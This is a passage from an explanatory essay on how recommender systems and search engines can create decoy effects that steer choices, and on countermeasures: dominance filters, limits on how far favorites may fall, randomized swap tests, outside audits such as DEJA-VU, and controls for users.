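The assumption that every product shares one curve is also doubtful, since a worse neighboring product helped a bottle of olive oil but hurt a logo in experiments. Separate curves for each category would help but would require more data. A similarity score for the whole group doesn't account for which product is worse, so a $450 flight would get the same boost as the better $400 flight.

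The method could also give a product less credit than it deserves. If a shop extended it to groups that include complements, and a camera sold better beside a matching bag, the shop would ignore those extra sales when deciding what to promote. It could still show the bag with the camera, because it chooses companions separately.

Meta's short-video recommender already divides the work in a similar way, so a designer could use its context-free predictor to choose the videos and its context-aware one only to arrange them. But the context-free scores would still include the average effect of neighboring videos in past feeds.

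### Neutralizing decoys on a finished page

Teppan and Felfernig (2009), in *Minimization of Product Utility Estimation Errors in Recommender Result Set Evaluations*, look for decoys on the page a recommender is about to show. As Mo and colleagues describe it, the method gives each item an objective score that ignores the rest of the page, and a second score that estimates how good the item will *seem* beside its neighbors. A gap between the two indicates a decoy effect, and the system rearranges the items to reduce it.

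A simple count illustrates this. A flight gains a point for each attribute on which it beats another flight on the page and loses a point for each on which it is worse. A $200 flight that takes 12 hours and a $400 flight that takes 8 both score 0. Adding a $450 flight that also takes 8 hours raises the $400 flight to 1, because the $400 flight beats the new one on price and ties on time, while the $200 flight stays at 0. An objective score that counts an hour as $50 rates the $200 and $400 flights equally, so the page now makes the $400 flight look better than it is.

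The system could fix this by dropping the $450 flight. It could also add a decoy for the $200 flight, such as a $250 flight that takes 12 hours, which would raise the $200 flight's count to 1 as well. The counts would then be even, but two of the four flights would be ones that hardly anyone should book.

Teppan and Felfernig later planned a "decoy filter" that would calculate which items to remove or add. They describe it alongside their experiments with savings accounts in *RecSys 2011 Workshop on Human Decision Making in Recommender Systems* (Felfernig, Chen and Mandl, 2011). One experiment used real accounts from an Austrian consumer site. When people chose between a two-year account paying 3% and a four-year account paying 3.77%, 34% took the four-year one. When a four-year account paying 3.6% was added to the list, 48% took the 3.77% account. With about 50 people in each group, a difference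 of this size could easily be due to chance.

To use this approach, a designer needs to know which items people compare and how they weigh the attributes, because the objective score uses those weights. Mo and colleagues object that Teppan and Felfernig calculated the page-dependent score from only the top-ranked items, whereas a shop's results span many rows and pages.

### Removing inferior products

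The simplest measure is to remove any product that another beats on every attribute, a use of dominance that Felfernig describes in *Biases in Decision Making*. This would remove the $450 flight and a subscription plan that costs more for the same rewards. It would keep a $700 flight that saves one more hour, even though that flight can make the $400 one look like a sensible compromise.

The drawback is that a product can look worse on paper and still suit someone. In the experiment with real accounts, 9 of 49 people chose a two-year account paying 2.75% although another listed two-year account paid 3%. Teppan and Felfernig attribute this to the reputation of the bank that offered it. A filter that compared only interest rates and terms would have removed the account those people chose.

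Deleting dominated products from the pool before the system builds any page also prevents it from hiding a better product to show a worse one. A rule that only forbids showing a product *beside* one that dominates it would allow this. In the simulation where travelers choose by regret, suppose a system that maximizes clicks must fill three slots from a coach, a worse coach, a train and a plane. When the page shows the worse coach, the train and the plane, 78.8% of travelers choose something, compared with 77.7% when the good coach replaces the worse one. Under that rule, the system would therefore show the worse coach and leave out the good one.

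The filter wouldn't suppress complements such as a bag and a camera, because they have no common scale on which one could dominate the other. It should slightly increase variety, because a deleted product usually resembles the one that beats it. But shoppers would lose some benefits of decoys, which can speed up decisions and make people more confident in them, according to *Biases in Group Decisions* (Felfernig, Atas and colleagues, 2018). Confidence based on a misleading comparison is a doubtful benefit, but seeing the price of another fast flight does inform a traveler. A site could give that information more fairly by stating the typical price of an 8-hour flight.

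A gentler version keeps the inferior product but moves it to another row. Shoppers tend to compare products in the same row, so this should weaken the effect without hiding anything.

### A limit on how far favorites may fall

The measures so far target inferior products, but a list-level system can also steer people by reordering a page or by leaving out a strong rival. A broader safeguard lets the system maximize clicks only among pages that keep enough of those clicks on what the person liked to begin with:

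$$\max_S\; C(S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(S) \ge F_U - \delta$$

As in Zhu and colleagues' manipulation score, $C$ is the click-through rate, $F$ is the favorites' share of clicks and $F_U$ is the baseline for that share. The designer chooses $\delta$, the largest acceptable drop. In their search simulation, a $\delta$ of 12 percentage points would have blocked the greedy strategy but none of the three trained rankers.

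This limit is poor at distinguishing decoys from good alternatives. When a page shows only the coach and the plane, the simulated traveler chooses its favorite, the plane, 52% of the time. Adding the worse coach, a decoy, lowers that share to 32%, and so does instead adding the train, a good alternative.

The odds between the two original options are more informative. Travelers choose the plane 1.11 times as often as the coach when only those two are shown, 1.16 times as often when the train is added, and 0.74 times as often when the worse coach is added instead. But a rule that kept these odds constant would enforce independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which also fails for harmless reasons. The rule would forbid adding a second bicycle that takes riders mainly from the first, or a bag that helps sell a camera.

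The limit on favorites would also work against variety. If someone's favorites are all thrillers, every click on a documentary lowers the favorites' share, even if the person is glad to have found it. An app like pass Culture, which exists to broaden what people do, would break the limit whenever it succeeded. The limit's baseline can also be wrong, since people who judge options one at a time can prefer the worse one. The limit makes more sense as an alarm that prompts someone to look at the page than as a hard constraint.

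### Swapping the suspect at random

A platform can test any item it suspects is a decoy by swapping it for a random product from the same results, as Mo and colleagues did with monitors, and randomly assigning visitors to the two versions. This test works without a definition of a decoy that covers every case.

The test should compare the target's sales with its competitor's instead of looking at the target's alone, because the replacement also takes customers. It should also use many different replacements, since one that resembles the competitor would take more of the competitor's customers.

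Detecting small effects takes a lot of traffic. A platform needs about 9,800 choices in each version to detect a shift from 50–50 to 52–48 between two options. On the flight site that Rafai and colleagues studied, that would take some 240,000 users per version. A platform can get more data by pooling all its pages that contain an inferior product, but then decoys that raise the neighboring product's share of choices may cancel out decoys that lower it.

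The test itself doesn't suppress any arrangement, but a designer might do so in response to the result. Replacing the bag shown beside a camera with a random product would lower the camera's sales, just as replacing a decoy would lower the target's, but people buy the bag. A neighbor that raises another product's sales is suspicious if almost nobody wants it, but probably not if it sells alongside that product.

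To detect whether a recommender is leaving out strong rivals to the products it shows, the platform has to insert a strong omitted product for a small random share of visitors. If many of them choose it, the system was probably leaving out something useful. Replacing products already on the page can't reveal such an omission.

### Audits from outside

Outsiders can't run experiments on a platform's own visitors, but they can copy its pages and test those on volunteers, as Mo and colleagues did. They can also count the inferior products, but the count alone means little because ordinary shops contain many accidental decoys. An auditor could shuffle the same 100 products many times and check whether inferior products appear next to better ones more often on the real page than on the shuffled pages. Even if they do, this would be only weak evidence, because recommenders also group similar items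 for innocent reasons.

The direction of the decoys is more informative. Accidental decoys should favor expensive products about as often as decoys do in the shuffled pages. If that rate is half, then among 1,000 independent decoys, the number favoring the expensive product would rarely fall outside 469 to 531 by chance. If the real number were 700, the platform would need to explain the difference, although outsiders would still not know its profit margins.

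Search engines need a different kind of audit. Chen and colleagues propose a measure called DEJA-VU for how far a search system's rankings could trigger decoy effects. They compared several systems on 97 search topics and found that counting decoy pairs wasn't enough. One reason is that a system that returns only poor results has no decoys, because there are no good results for them to make look better. The measure therefore also accounts for the quality of the results. Two modern search models, ColBERT and SPLADE, returned better results and were less vulnerable to decoys, especially near the top of the list. At least in search, then, reducing decoys doesn't have to make results less relevant. Useful variety can also survive, because a page on a different aspect of the topic isn't a decoy.

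An audit requires little from the platform, but an auditor who checked only the displayed items would miss a competing item that the slate leaves out. Finding it would require searching the rest of the catalog.

### Controls for the person choosing

Letting people sort the page is the most familiar control, but it doesn't separate a decoy from its target. Sorting the three flights by price lists them as $200, $400 and $450, with the decoy next to its target. Sorting by duration also puts the two side by side.

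Removing an attribute can work better. Mo and colleagues describe a tool by Dimara and others that lets people remove distracting attributes. A traveler who removes duration sees only three prices and has no reason to let the $450 flight affect the choice between the other two. Mo and colleagues also cite research in which the decoy effect was stronger with precise prices than with rounded ones.

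Another control is to ask people to rate each attribute separately. In a study that Felfernig, Atas and colleagues describe, groups of five or six people rated restaurants after reading reviews. When they gave a single star rating, reviews with the negative points at the beginning and end led to lower scores than reviews with the positive points there. When they rated ambience, price, quality and location separately, the order of the points made no significant difference. The study tested a position effect, so it is only a hint that separate ratings would also help with decoys.

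Such controls preserve complements and variety, because the recommender still shows the same items. But they take effort, and people who hurry through a page are the least likely to use them. A platform could turn one on by default, such as a filter that collapses flights that cost more for the same journey time and shows how many it has hidden.

Asking people to justify their choice could strengthen the decoy effect. Felfernig, Atas and colleagues report a study in which groups discussed a shortlist of job candidates, and the effect was stronger when the participants were responsible for the decision. They had to find arguments for their choice, and one was that it was better than an inferior candidate on the list.
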